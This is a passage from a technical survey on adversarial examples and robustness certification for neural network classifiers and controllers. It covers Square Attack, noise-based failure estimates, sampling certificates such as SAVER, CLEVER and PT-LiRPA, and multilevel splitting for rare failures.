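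The flat-boundary calculation applies to real networks only if their boundaries are nearly flat at the relevant scale. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) tested this indirectly in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that if the boundary curves little enough, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest harmful change before the classifier fails. If an attacker can choose the best change within a random $m$-dimensional subspace, the factor falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$.

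They checked the subspace formula on four networks, using 1,000 random images for each. When $m$ was a hundredth of $d$, the formula predicted that the shortest harmful change in the subspace would be ten times as long as the shortest one overall. The measured averages were 4% to 10% higher than predicted, which is good evidence that the boundaries were close to flat. The test did not cover purely random noise ($m=1$), but they gave an example of it in which a network mistook a cauliflower for an artichoke. The random noise that caused the error was clearly visible and far larger than the worst-case change.

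The subspace result might suggest that uniform sampling becomes easier in a random subspace, since it has fewer dimensions. But the boundary is also further away there. Putting $m$ for $d$ and $D\sqrt{d/m}$ for $D$ in the bound gives

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{m}\left(\frac{D}{r}\right)^2\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{D}{r}\right)^2\right),$$

so the bound does not improve. In the CIFAR-10 example, a typical subspace with fewer than about 123 dimensions does not reach the boundary within the ball at all.

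#### Predicting the nearest failure from noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate in random noise to predict the distance to the nearest failure. Their noise adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value of the image. If the boundary is flat and the classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies, then

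$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest failure is at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at distance $\sigma\sqrt d = 5.54$, more than 20 times further away.

Whether the testers find any errors therefore depends on the size of the noise. At $\sigma=0.1$, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one error in 459 noisy copies. If they draw uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around the same image, the share of points that fail is below $10^{-140}$. The errors found with large noise are far from the image, so they can be evidence of failures close to it only under the assumption that the boundary is flat.

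To test that assumption, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that causes a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest failure that a gradient attack could find. They used several classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most results lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), whose failures were further away than predicted. The attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, so some failures may have been closer than the plots indicate.

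An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception, because its robustness to small changes had improved but its accuracy in noise had not. A noise test without errors also does not guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest failure. If a model makes no errors on 459 noisy copies, testers can conclude with 99% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. With a flat boundary, the nearest failure would then be at least 0.23 away, but a small enclosed failure region could lie much closer and add almost nothing to the error rate.

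Noise tests are still useful for checking a supposed defence. Some published defences resisted gradient attacks only because they made the gradient vanish, leaving the attack without a direction to follow. Ford and colleagues found that none of the ones they examined improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

#### Results that do not assume a flat boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies fail, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a failure. A flat boundary keeps the failures as far away as possible. Ford and colleagues found that five networks were close to this limit. But the theorem bounds distances from the noisy copies, so the original image could be further from a failure.

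*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a result by Shafahi and colleagues that applies to the original images. It assumes that a classifier assigns a class to less than half of the cube of possible images, and that the probability density of that class stays below a fixed limit. Under these assumptions, the probability that an image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby approaches 1 as the dimension grows, even if the allowed change per pixel shrinks. The bound can be uninformative for natural images because they occupy a very thin part of the cube, so their density can rise steeply with the dimension.

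### Why one gradient step can be enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that near-flatness is typical of a simple kind of network. Their network has one layer of $k$ units with random weights, and the sign of its output $f(x)$ decides between two classes. The input has length $\sqrt d$. With high probability, the following then holds:

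- The output $f(x)$ has a size of about 1, independent of the dimension.
- The gradient also has a length of about 1.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$.

A step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of $f$. This step is about $\sqrt d$ times shorter than the input, or about 55 times shorter for an input with 3,072 values. A step in a random direction would have to be about as long as the input to have a similar effect.

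The theorem requires that the number of units not grow exponentially with the dimension. For the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the layer must also be somewhat wider than the input. More importantly, the theorem assumes random weights, so it does not cover trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training can make a network fairly resistant to single-step attacks, although multi-step attacks still succeeded against networks trained only on single-step ones.

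### Recent measurements of the regions

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the volume of failing inputs around an image must be very small, since otherwise a few noisy copies of the image would be enough to find an adversarial example. This argument gives only an upper bound on the volume. After 4,603 random draws without a failure, testers can say with 99% confidence that the share of inputs that fail is at most one in a thousand, but they can't tell whether it is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-27}$.

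Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from images of random noise, followed the gradient until the network was confident of the chosen class, and calculated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this number was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions of lower dimension, but the dimension was still about 250 for the most robust networks.

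They conclude that each class region fills nearly all of image space, but the measurements do not establish this if "fills" refers to volume. A network can't be more than 90% confident of two classes at once, so the ten regions do not overlap and can't each cover most of the cube. High dimension does not imply large volume either, since even a tiny ball has the full 3,072 dimensions. The sampled images also began as random noise, and they keep most of that noise's variation if the gradient moves them only a little. The results are, however, good evidence that the regions come close to almost every point. For the regions of highest dimension, the average squared distance from a random image to the sampled point was close to zero, compared with 512 between two random images.

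Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, combined random sampling with a gradient attack. The attack checks whether the decision boundary lies within a small distance of each sampled input, and the fraction of inputs for which it does gives the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, a smaller boundary volume went with higher accuracy. The layer includes legitimate boundaries, such as the one between cats and dogs, so its volume does not measure the share of inputs on which the model fails.

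Estimating the failing share directly by uniform sampling would be difficult for the same reason as the search. If the share is $10^{-27}$, a billion draws will almost certainly include no failures, and the estimate will be zero.

### How many queries an attack needs

An attacker may see only a network's answers to queries, each of which is one function evaluation. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries such an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as an attacker who knows the network completely. The querying attacker has unlimited computing power and fully knows the task and the training method, but does not know the training data. Each query returns only the predicted class, not its score.

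Their lower bound uses the same counting argument as the limit for direct search: $q$ yes-or-no answers let an attacker choose between at most $2^q$ attack plans. If any single plan works against at most a fraction $s$ of the networks that training might produce, then $2^q$ plans work against at most $2^q s$ of them. To succeed with probability $1-\kappa$, the attacker needs at least

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

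queries. The bound is high when training on different samples leads to very different errors.

Głuch and Urbanke report a lower bound on the number of queries, proportional to $d$, for quadratic networks on a synthetic task with two concentric spheres. A few thousand queries could satisfy such a bound at $d=3{,}072$, so it is compatible with attacks far faster than uniform sampling. They also proved a lower bound proportional to the number of training examples for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, but on a task with only two dimensions. The classifier's errors depend on the local arrangement of examples, so what an attacker learns in one place is of little use elsewhere.

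### Square Attack

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random changes and needs no gradient, but it is very different from pure random search. The version that changes each colour value by at most $\epsilon$ works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour value of a stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and apply that shift to the whole square.
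3. Evaluate the new image. Keep the change if $f$ has risen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that become smaller on a fixed schedule, until the classifier fails or the evaluations run out.

Keeping improvements greatly reduces the number of evaluations needed in the cube where all 3,072 values matter equally. Suppose that every value changes by exactly $\epsilon$ up or down, and that the classifier fails once 60% of the changes are in the harmful direction. If the testers choose all the directions afresh for each draw, each draw has a probability of at most $2\times10^{-27}$ of causing a failure. They could instead start from one random choice, reverse one value's direction at a time and keep each reversal that raises $f$. About half of the changes are harmful at the start, so the testers need about 308 improvements. Roughly every second reversal is an improvement, so the search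 takes about 616 evaluations.

The squares make the search faster still. Convolutional networks use small filters that combine neighbouring pixels, so shifting a patch uniformly can affect a filter more strongly than making the same number of scattered changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The attack took 73 evaluations on average with squares, and 401 when they changed the same number of values at scattered positions and chose each direction separately. Both versions fooled the network on every image, so the search succeeds even without squares as long as it keeps its improvements.

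The attack was run on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against three ordinarily trained networks, with at most 10,000 evaluations per image. It could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range. It failed on 0.3% of the correctly classified images for one network and on 0.0% for the other two. For one of these two, the initial stripes alone were enough on at least half of the images. Each success is an adversarial example, so almost every tested image had one within the limit.

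#### What a failed attack leaves open

A Square Attack run that finds nothing gives no comparable guarantee. The bound $(1-p)^n$ does not apply because the attack makes small changes to its best image so far and may be unable to reach a separate failure region. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a variant without limits on the change converges, but only to a point where the slope is nearly zero, which could be a low local maximum. Reserving a fifth of the evaluations for uniform draws would restore a bound, but with $p=2\times10^{-27}$, a 99% chance of finding a failure would take about $10^{28}$ evaluations.

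In one of their experiments, other attacks missed most of the failures. They attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network with changes of straight-line length up to 2.5 and measured the share of images that the network still classified correctly after each attack.

| Attack | Images that appear safe |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack, one start | 69.2% |
| Gradient attack, 100 starts | 36.0% |
| Square Attack, one run | 2.4% |

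Testers who used only the gradient attack would have thought the network much safer than it was. On another MNIST network, which many researchers had attacked with no limit on computing power, Square Attack lowered the share of apparently safe images from 93.33% to 92.58%. A better attack might lower that share further. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise treats curves of accuracy against the size of the change as estimates, because the attacks that produce them may miss smaller harmful changes.

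### Controllers with few inputs

The flat-boundary calculation gives a very different result for the delivery robot's controller, which has only five inputs. If the boundary of a failure region lies a fifth of the way from a tested state to the edge of a ball, 13 uniform draws from that ball have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If the boundary is four fifths of the way to the edge, 536 draws give the same chance. The noise formula of Ford and colleagues also gives a different result in few dimensions, where the nearest failure is not much closer than a typical noisy copy. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest failure is again at distance 0.23, but in three dimensions a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 away.

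Random search therefore finds broad failures easily when a system has few inputs, but failures may also be narrow. It still takes 8.7 billion draws to find a software fault confined to a ball of radius 0.01 in the robot's cube. A controller that has learned a separate response for each of many situations may also have many unrelated local faults, as the nearest-neighbour classifier does in two dimensions.

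If the robot steers by camera, the network has thousands of inputs, and the size of the failure region depends on which images the testers count as possible. They can search over arbitrary pixel changes, or only over the few numbers that describe a simulated scene. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared similar choices on an artificial classification task where they knew the correct answer for every input. When they allowed arbitrary changes, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When they allowed only images that the task could produce, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining errors tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, where the images are also hard for people.

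Searching over scenes is a reasonable way to look for failures in ordinary operation, but the results do not apply when an attacker can alter individual pixels.

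## Certificates for neural networks from sampled inputs

Random draws may never hit a small failure region, but a search that finds no failures still limits how common failures can be. A sampling-based certificate states this limit as an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence. To compute the bound, testers draw $n$ independent inputs from a chosen distribution, run the network on each, and record whether the output meets a given requirement.

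Suppose a network is tested on 4,603 independently drawn inputs and never fails. If the failure probability were 0.001 or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most $0.999^{4603}$, just under 1%. The testers can therefore state with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. This is the quantile guarantee with a fixed pass mark in place of the worst result found. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size or design.

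If a team tested only networks with a failure probability of exactly 0.001, about ten in every thousand would pass, and all ten certificates would be wrong. Even with a correct certificate, a classifier that handles a million images a day could mislabel almost a thousand of them.

If any of the 4,603 draws fails, the testers can't issue this certificate. They also can't repeat the test with new draws until none fail, because a network with a failure probability of 0.001 would eventually pass. They can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but the same claim then takes about 6,600 draws.

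### Why an attacker is not covered

The certificate bounds the probability of failure for inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose an input that fails however rare such inputs are. In the CIFAR-10 example with a flat boundary, about $2\times10^{-29}$ of the ball fails. Practically every set of 4,603 draws would contain no failures, and the claim that the failure probability is below 0.001 would be true. An attacker with access to the gradient could still cause a failure in one step.

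Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, warn that high-probability certificates may fail completely against adversaries, and they recommend separate methods for random and adversarial inputs. They consider random noise the better model for many applications, such as those with unpredictable measurement errors. As evidence that random noise can also be dangerous, they cite experiments in which small uniform noise made MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks misclassify well over 10% of inputs.

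### Random noise around one image

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, use sampling to find how much random noise a classifier tolerates. Let $i^*$ be the correct label of an image, $i$ one wrong label, and $f_i(x)$ the network's score for label $i$. The margin is

$$g_i(x) = f_{i^*}(x) - f_i(x),$$

and a negative margin means a misclassification. They draw $N$ noisy copies of the image and record the smallest margin. If it is not negative and

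$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+1\right),$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$ the noise makes the margin negative with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

The theorem comes from scenario optimisation, a method in control theory that replaces a requirement on nearly all random cases with the same requirement on a finite sample. The method can handle problems with many unknowns, but here the only unknown is the smallest margin, and the simpler formula for the quantile guarantee needs fewer draws. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, it requires 11,508 draws, while the theorem requires 25,026. Each run of the network returns all ten scores, so the testers can also cover all nine wrong labels of an MNIST digit with the same draws by using the smallest of the nine margins.

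To find the largest tolerable noise, Anderson and Sojoudi add uniform random noise between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ to each pixel and adjust $\alpha$ by bisection. They reduce $\alpha$ if any draw has a negative margin and increase it otherwise, using fresh draws at every step. Each step could pass by chance, so the total error probability can grow with the number of steps. By the union bound, it is at most 0.0002 for twenty steps with $\delta=10^{-5}$.

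They tested fully connected MNIST networks, averaging over ten images, and compared the results with those of PROVEN, a method from 2019. On ReLU networks, their certified values of $\alpha$ were between 7 and 44 times as large as PROVEN's at the same $\varepsilon$. The difference comes from PROVEN's first step, which bounds the margin above and below by linear functions that must hold for every input in the region. PROVEN uses the randomness of the noise only after this step. The linear bounds are probably looser in larger networks, and the improvement was greatest for larger and deeper ones. On linear classifiers, where the bounds are exact, the two methods gave much closer results.

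An attacker may still need only a small change to fool a network with a large certified $\alpha$. Suppose the margin is linear and gives equal weight to all 784 pixels. The noise level $\alpha$ that causes errors with probability 0.001 is then about 16 times the change per pixel that an attacker needs. So a certificate for $\alpha=0.16$ could be correct even if an attacker can fool the network by changing each pixel by just over 0.01.

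### Safe sets for a network's output

A controller's outputs are often positions or commands that should stay within a safe set. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that checks whether outputs fall in such a set with a required probability. For each sampled output, it calculates the signed distance to the set's boundary, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. If the highest signed distance is positive, the set would have to grow by that distance to include every sampled output. If it is negative, the set could shrink by that distance and still include them all.

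Let $\Delta$ be the permitted failure probability and $\beta$ the permitted chance of a false certificate. SAVER's scenario method requires

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right)$$

draws. Its other method uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error $\varepsilon$ in the estimated share of outputs below a threshold. It requires as many draws as the Chernoff bound but holds for all thresholds at once, so the testers can choose a threshold after they have seen the results.

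The table lists the number of draws for SAVER's three examples, all at 99.9% confidence. The last column gives the number of draws that the quantile guarantee would need.

| Example | Required probability | DKW | Scenario | Quantile guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | 6,905 |
| MNIST classifier with noise | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 | 688 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 90% | 381 | 126 | 66 |

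Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues drew the small ReLU network's four inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. The safe set was a disc of radius 20,000. Both methods certified it and then suggested a smaller disc, with a radius of about 16,200 for the scenario method and 767 for DKW. The DKW disc contains 99.9% of the sampled outputs, but the estimate can be off by 0.1 percentage points, so the true share could be as low as 99.8%, which is below the requirement.

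In the taxiing example, a network steers a simulated Cessna from camera images with added noise. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres, with a probability of at least 90%. Neither method could certify the 1-metre limit. The scenario method extended it to 2.25 metres and DKW to 1.9 metres. The DKW error was 10 percentage points, so the 1.9-metre limit supports a probability of only 80%.

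A refused certificate doesn't prove that the system breaks the requirement. An aircraft that missed the limit in 5% of runs would meet the 90% requirement, but it would have only a 0.2% chance of completing 126 runs without a miss. SAVER's guarantees all apply to most draws from the chosen distribution, not to every input.

### Random inputs with a local test around each one

A certificate can cover small deliberate changes to an input if the requirement includes them. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw ordinary inputs at random and use a local test to measure the distance from each one to the nearest input that the network labels differently. An input counts as a failure if this distance is less than $\rho$ and the network's confidence in its label is at least $\kappa$. The confidence condition is necessary because any network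 that uses more than one label has inputs right next to a boundary between labels.

If the testers fixed one pair $(\rho,\kappa)$ in advance, they could use the worked certificate directly. Blohm and colleagues instead make the claim for all pairs at once, so that the testers can later look up a safe distance for any confidence level. They plot each input as a point in a plane, with its distance from the local test and its confidence as coordinates. The failures for a given pair are the points in a corner-shaped region, with distance below $\rho$ and confidence at least $\kappa$. The sample must be an $\varepsilon$-net for these corners, which means it contains a point in every corner that has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$.

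The number of draws depends on how flexibly the corners can separate points. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. Two suitably placed points allow this, but three never do. A corner that contains both the point with the greatest distance and the point with the lowest confidence also contains the third. The VC dimension is therefore 2, and $s$ draws form an $\varepsilon$-net with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

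$$s \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+2\ln(2s)-\ln\bigl(1-e^{-s\varepsilon/8}\bigr)\right).$$

The guarantee does not depend on the dimension of the input space, because the corners lie in a plane whether the input is five sensor readings or a photograph. The computation each local test requires still depends on the network.

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.005$, the formula requires 989,534 draws. A single pair fixed in advance would require 52,981, so allowing any pair to be chosen afterwards takes about 19 times as many. If at least a fraction $p_{\min}$ of inputs reach confidence $\kappa$, the failing share of those inputs is below $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, which is a weaker bound than $\varepsilon$. Blohm and colleagues used $p_{\min}=0.01$, so almost a million draws support a limit of 1%, with a total confidence of 99%.

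#### What the local test contributes

One of the two local tests Blohm and colleagues used was auto_LiRPA, a formal verification tool that can prove that no change below a certain size alters an input's label. With this test, the certificate covers every small change to most inputs. It therefore protects against an attacker who alters a randomly drawn image, but not against one who also chooses which image to alter.

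The other test was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps. It returns the distance to the nearest failure it finds, but a closer one may exist, so the certificate guarantees only that PGD will rarely find a failure within $\rho$. Gradient attacks can miss many failures, as one did on the MNIST network where Square Attack found failures for most of the images that had appeared safe.

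The tests covered 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters. Each run used 989,534 draws with PGD, or 31,635 draws with auto_LiRPA for a weaker limit of 5%. Certifying the largest network with PGD took about 39 minutes when the network had ordinary training and 5 hours when it had adversarial training. In 211 of 230 runs, results on held-out images were consistent with the guarantee at all confidence levels. Many of the 19 violations came from particular splits of the data. This check used the same local test as the certificate, so it could not detect failures that PGD misses.

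#### What the sampling distribution contributes

The guarantee requires independent draws from the distribution that the network will face in service. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million new photographs, so they added Gaussian noise to images from the validation data. They proved that if the probability of any event differs by at most $\Lambda$ between the two distributions, the limit on the failing share becomes

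$$\frac{\varepsilon+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$, a difference of $\Lambda=0.001$ raises the limit from 1% to 12%. At $\Lambda=0.005$ the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Noisy copies of validation images could easily differ from new photographs by more than that. The agreement on unseen images is therefore better evidence for the method in practice than the theorem.

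### Extreme-value estimates for every input

Every certificate so far may fail on some share of inputs. With extreme-value theory, a sample can support claims about all inputs, but these claims hold only if the assumed distribution of extreme values is correct.

#### CLEVER

CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates how far an attacker has to move an image $x_0$ to change its label. Let $g$ be the margin between the correct label and a wrong one, and suppose that $L$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for $g$ within a distance $R$ of $x_0$. Then no change shorter than both $g(x_0)/L$ and $R$ can make the margin negative. A proof that $L$ is valid would guarantee this for every input within that distance.

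CLEVER estimates $L$ instead. It draws batches of inputs from the ball, calculates the length of the gradient at each one, and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits a Weibull distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima and uses the fitted limit as $L$.

Ian Goodfellow objected in the same year that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound, and that masked gradients inflate the score. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels. Its output is then constant between the levels, so the gradient is zero at almost every draw. The estimated $L$ is zero and the score takes its highest possible value, $R$, although the rounding has hardly made the network harder to fool.

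Weng and colleagues responded with an extension that replaces such a rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. This works if the testers know which part of the network masks the gradient and can find a suitable replacement for it. It does not help if the slope is steep only in a region that no draw hits, like the narrow peak in the hill-and-peak example.

#### PT-LiRPA

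Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, put sampled extremes inside a formal verifier. Verifiers of the LiRPA family enclose each unit of a network between straight lines, which they combine into a linear bound on the output. If the value $z$ entering a ReLU unit always lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

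$$\max(0,z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

A narrower range gives a tighter bound. Standard verifiers calculate ranges that are certain to contain every possible $z$ but are often much too wide. PT-LiRPA instead uses the range from the lowest to the highest $z$ in a random sample.

In an example with two inputs, the network's output lies between $-33.0$ and 18.9. CROWN, a standard verifier, gives bounds of $-42$ and 24.3. With ranges of $z$ taken from 10,000 draws, the bounds become $-34.4$ and 24.2. The lower bound is clearly tighter, but the proof no longer covers every input, because a value of $z$ outside the sampled range can lie above the line.

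One of the paper's theorems applies Wilks's formula to each unit and combines the results into a final bound that holds, with a chosen confidence, for at least a chosen share of inputs. The paper uses the formula for a single limit, although each range has two sampled ends and so needs more draws (93 instead of 59 for a 95/95 guarantee). With the two-ended formula, 350,000 draws for each unit of a 2,048-unit network guarantee the bound for only about 91% of inputs with 99% confidence.

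Another theorem widens each range by de Haan's allowance to try to cover every input. If the allowance at each end is too small with probability at most $p$, all the ranges of a network with $m$ units are valid with probability at least $1-2mp$. For 2,048 units and 99% confidence, $p$ has to be about 2.4 in a million. The method estimates the tail index $a$ from the sample, which Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky advise against. The published formula also has the wrong exponent, $-a$ instead of the $-1/a$ in de Haan's law. For $a=10$ and $p=0.01$, it gives an allowance of 9.5 times the gap between the two most extreme values, when the allowance should be 994 times the gap.

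In the example with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues applied the allowance directly to the output and got an upper limit of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. In higher dimensions, the sampled range can miss far more. For example, a unit that adds up 784 pixel changes, each between $-1$ and 1, has a maximum of 784, but the highest of 350,000 random draws is typically about 75. A bound based on the sampled range could therefore hold for almost every random change but fail for one chosen by an attacker.

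Marzari and colleagues argue that the linear bounds usually have enough slack to make up for ranges that are slightly too narrow. They compared the bounds with exact calculations on only one image, using an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units. The results are encouraging, as the bounds contained the true range for all ten outputs and were tighter than those of a standard verifier.

They then measured the largest change per pixel that each method certifies, averaged over ten images. The table shows four of the seven networks. Every method except CROWN has a stated confidence of at least 99%.

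| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, ReLU | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

The columns give different guarantees. CROWN proves that no change up to the given size alters the label, whereas PROVEN bounds the probability that random noise alters it. The randomized smoothing guarantee applies to a different classifier, one that averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of the image. PT-LiRPA's guarantee covers every change up to the given size, but only if the fitted tails are right. Its value for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network is 3.6 times CROWN's. Some of that gain may come from CROWN's bounds being looser than necessary,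 and some from sampled ranges that are too narrow. Only an exact verifier or a successful attack could show how much comes from each.

### Learning where a network meets its requirement

The delivery robot's testers may want to know where the controller is safe, so that a simpler backup can take over elsewhere. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) proposes RF-ProVe, a method that describes the safe part of the input region as a collection of boxes.

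1. Draw 20,000 inputs uniformly and record whether the network meets the requirement at each.
2. Train many shallow decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the input region into boxes by repeatedly splitting it at a value of one input.
3. Select the boxes that contain only successful draws.
4. Draw $n=\ln\delta/\ln R$ new inputs in each selected box and keep the box if all of them succeed.
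5. Estimate what share of the safe region the boxes cover, and add trees until the share is large enough.

The fourth step applies the worked certificate to a box. With $R=0.995$ and $\delta=0.001$, 1,379 successful draws give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. On two of the three control tasks that Marzari and colleagues examined, this step reduced the unsafe share of the boxes' volume from about 3.5% to 0.3%.

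The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. If the program tests 1,000 boxes that are all slightly worse than the limit, about one of them passes. To be 99.9% confident in all 1,000 at once, the testers need 2,757 draws per box, about twice as many as they need for a single box.

The program also skips the new draws if a box already contains at least $n$ successful draws from the first step. Those draws are not an independent test, because the tree placed the box's edges to exclude the failed draws from that step. The testers can avoid this by always drawing new inputs.

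The paper also includes a coverage theorem, but its conditions are hard to meet. The safe region must consist exactly of boxes with sides of a certain minimum length, while the safe regions of ReLU networks usually have slanted edges. Every cube of the finest grid must also contain at least $n$ draws from the first sample. For a network with four inputs and 32 divisions along each, that would take more than a billion draws instead of 20,000. The coverage figures in the experiments are therefore direct estimates from 10,000 new draws.

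The hardest control task was Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace benchmark where the target was to cover 90% of the safe region. PREMAP is a formal method whose boxes contain no unsafe inputs, and ε-ProVe is an earlier sampling method that uses a single decision tree.

| Method | Boxes | Coverage | Unsafe share of the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
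| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe was not always the fastest. On a lunar landing task, RF-ProVe took 59 seconds and ε-ProVe took 12, but RF-ProVe described the safe region with 42 boxes, compared with 440 for ε-ProVe.

Uniform sampling measures the unsafe share as a fraction of volume. If the delivery robot spent half its time in the unsafe 0.3% of the boxes, the controller would break its requirement half the time, and the backup would never take over.

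## Failures too rare to find by direct sampling

If $n$ independent test inputs all pass, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. Lowering this bound to $10^{-9}$ takes 3 billion tests without a failure. When the failure probability is far below $1/n$, the observed failure rate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$ (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

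Multilevel splitting and importance sampling can estimate the probability of rare failures with far fewer evaluations than direct sampling. Both give estimates rather than certificates, and both depend on knowing or discovering where the failures are.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. Let the system fail when $f(x)\ge 0$, and choose thresholds $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_K = 0$. An input can pass a threshold only if it passes all the lower ones, so the failure probability is

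$$p = P(f\ge t_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(f\ge t_k \mid f\ge t_{k-1}).$$

If each factor is 0.1, nine levels give $0.1^9 = 10^{-9}$. The regions above the thresholds are nested, like the improving sets of pure adaptive search. The adaptive version of the method sets the thresholds as it runs.

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the test distribution.
2. Set the threshold so that the best tenth of the inputs pass it, but never above zero.
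3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are $N$ inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of $M$ steps that rejects any step below the threshold, so that the copies spread out over the region above it.
5. Return to the second step until the threshold reaches zero, and then multiply the fractions that passed at each level.

If the thresholds are fixed and the walks produce independent draws, then with $N=10{,}000$ and nine levels, each with conditional probability 0.1, the standard error is 9% of the true probability. Plain sampling needs about $1.2\times10^{11}$ evaluations for the same accuracy. Splitting needs 10,000 initial draws and eight rounds of walks, or about 80 million evaluations if each walk has 1,000 steps.

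The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. In the CIFAR-10 example with a flat boundary, about $2\times10^{-29}$ of the ball fails. With the same settings, splitting would need 29 levels and about 280 million evaluations, although walks in 3,072 dimensions may need to be longer.

#### Tests on neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They added a rule that stops the algorithm and returns zero if the running estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum, such as $10^{-109}$. Without this rule, the algorithm would run forever on a network that never fails.

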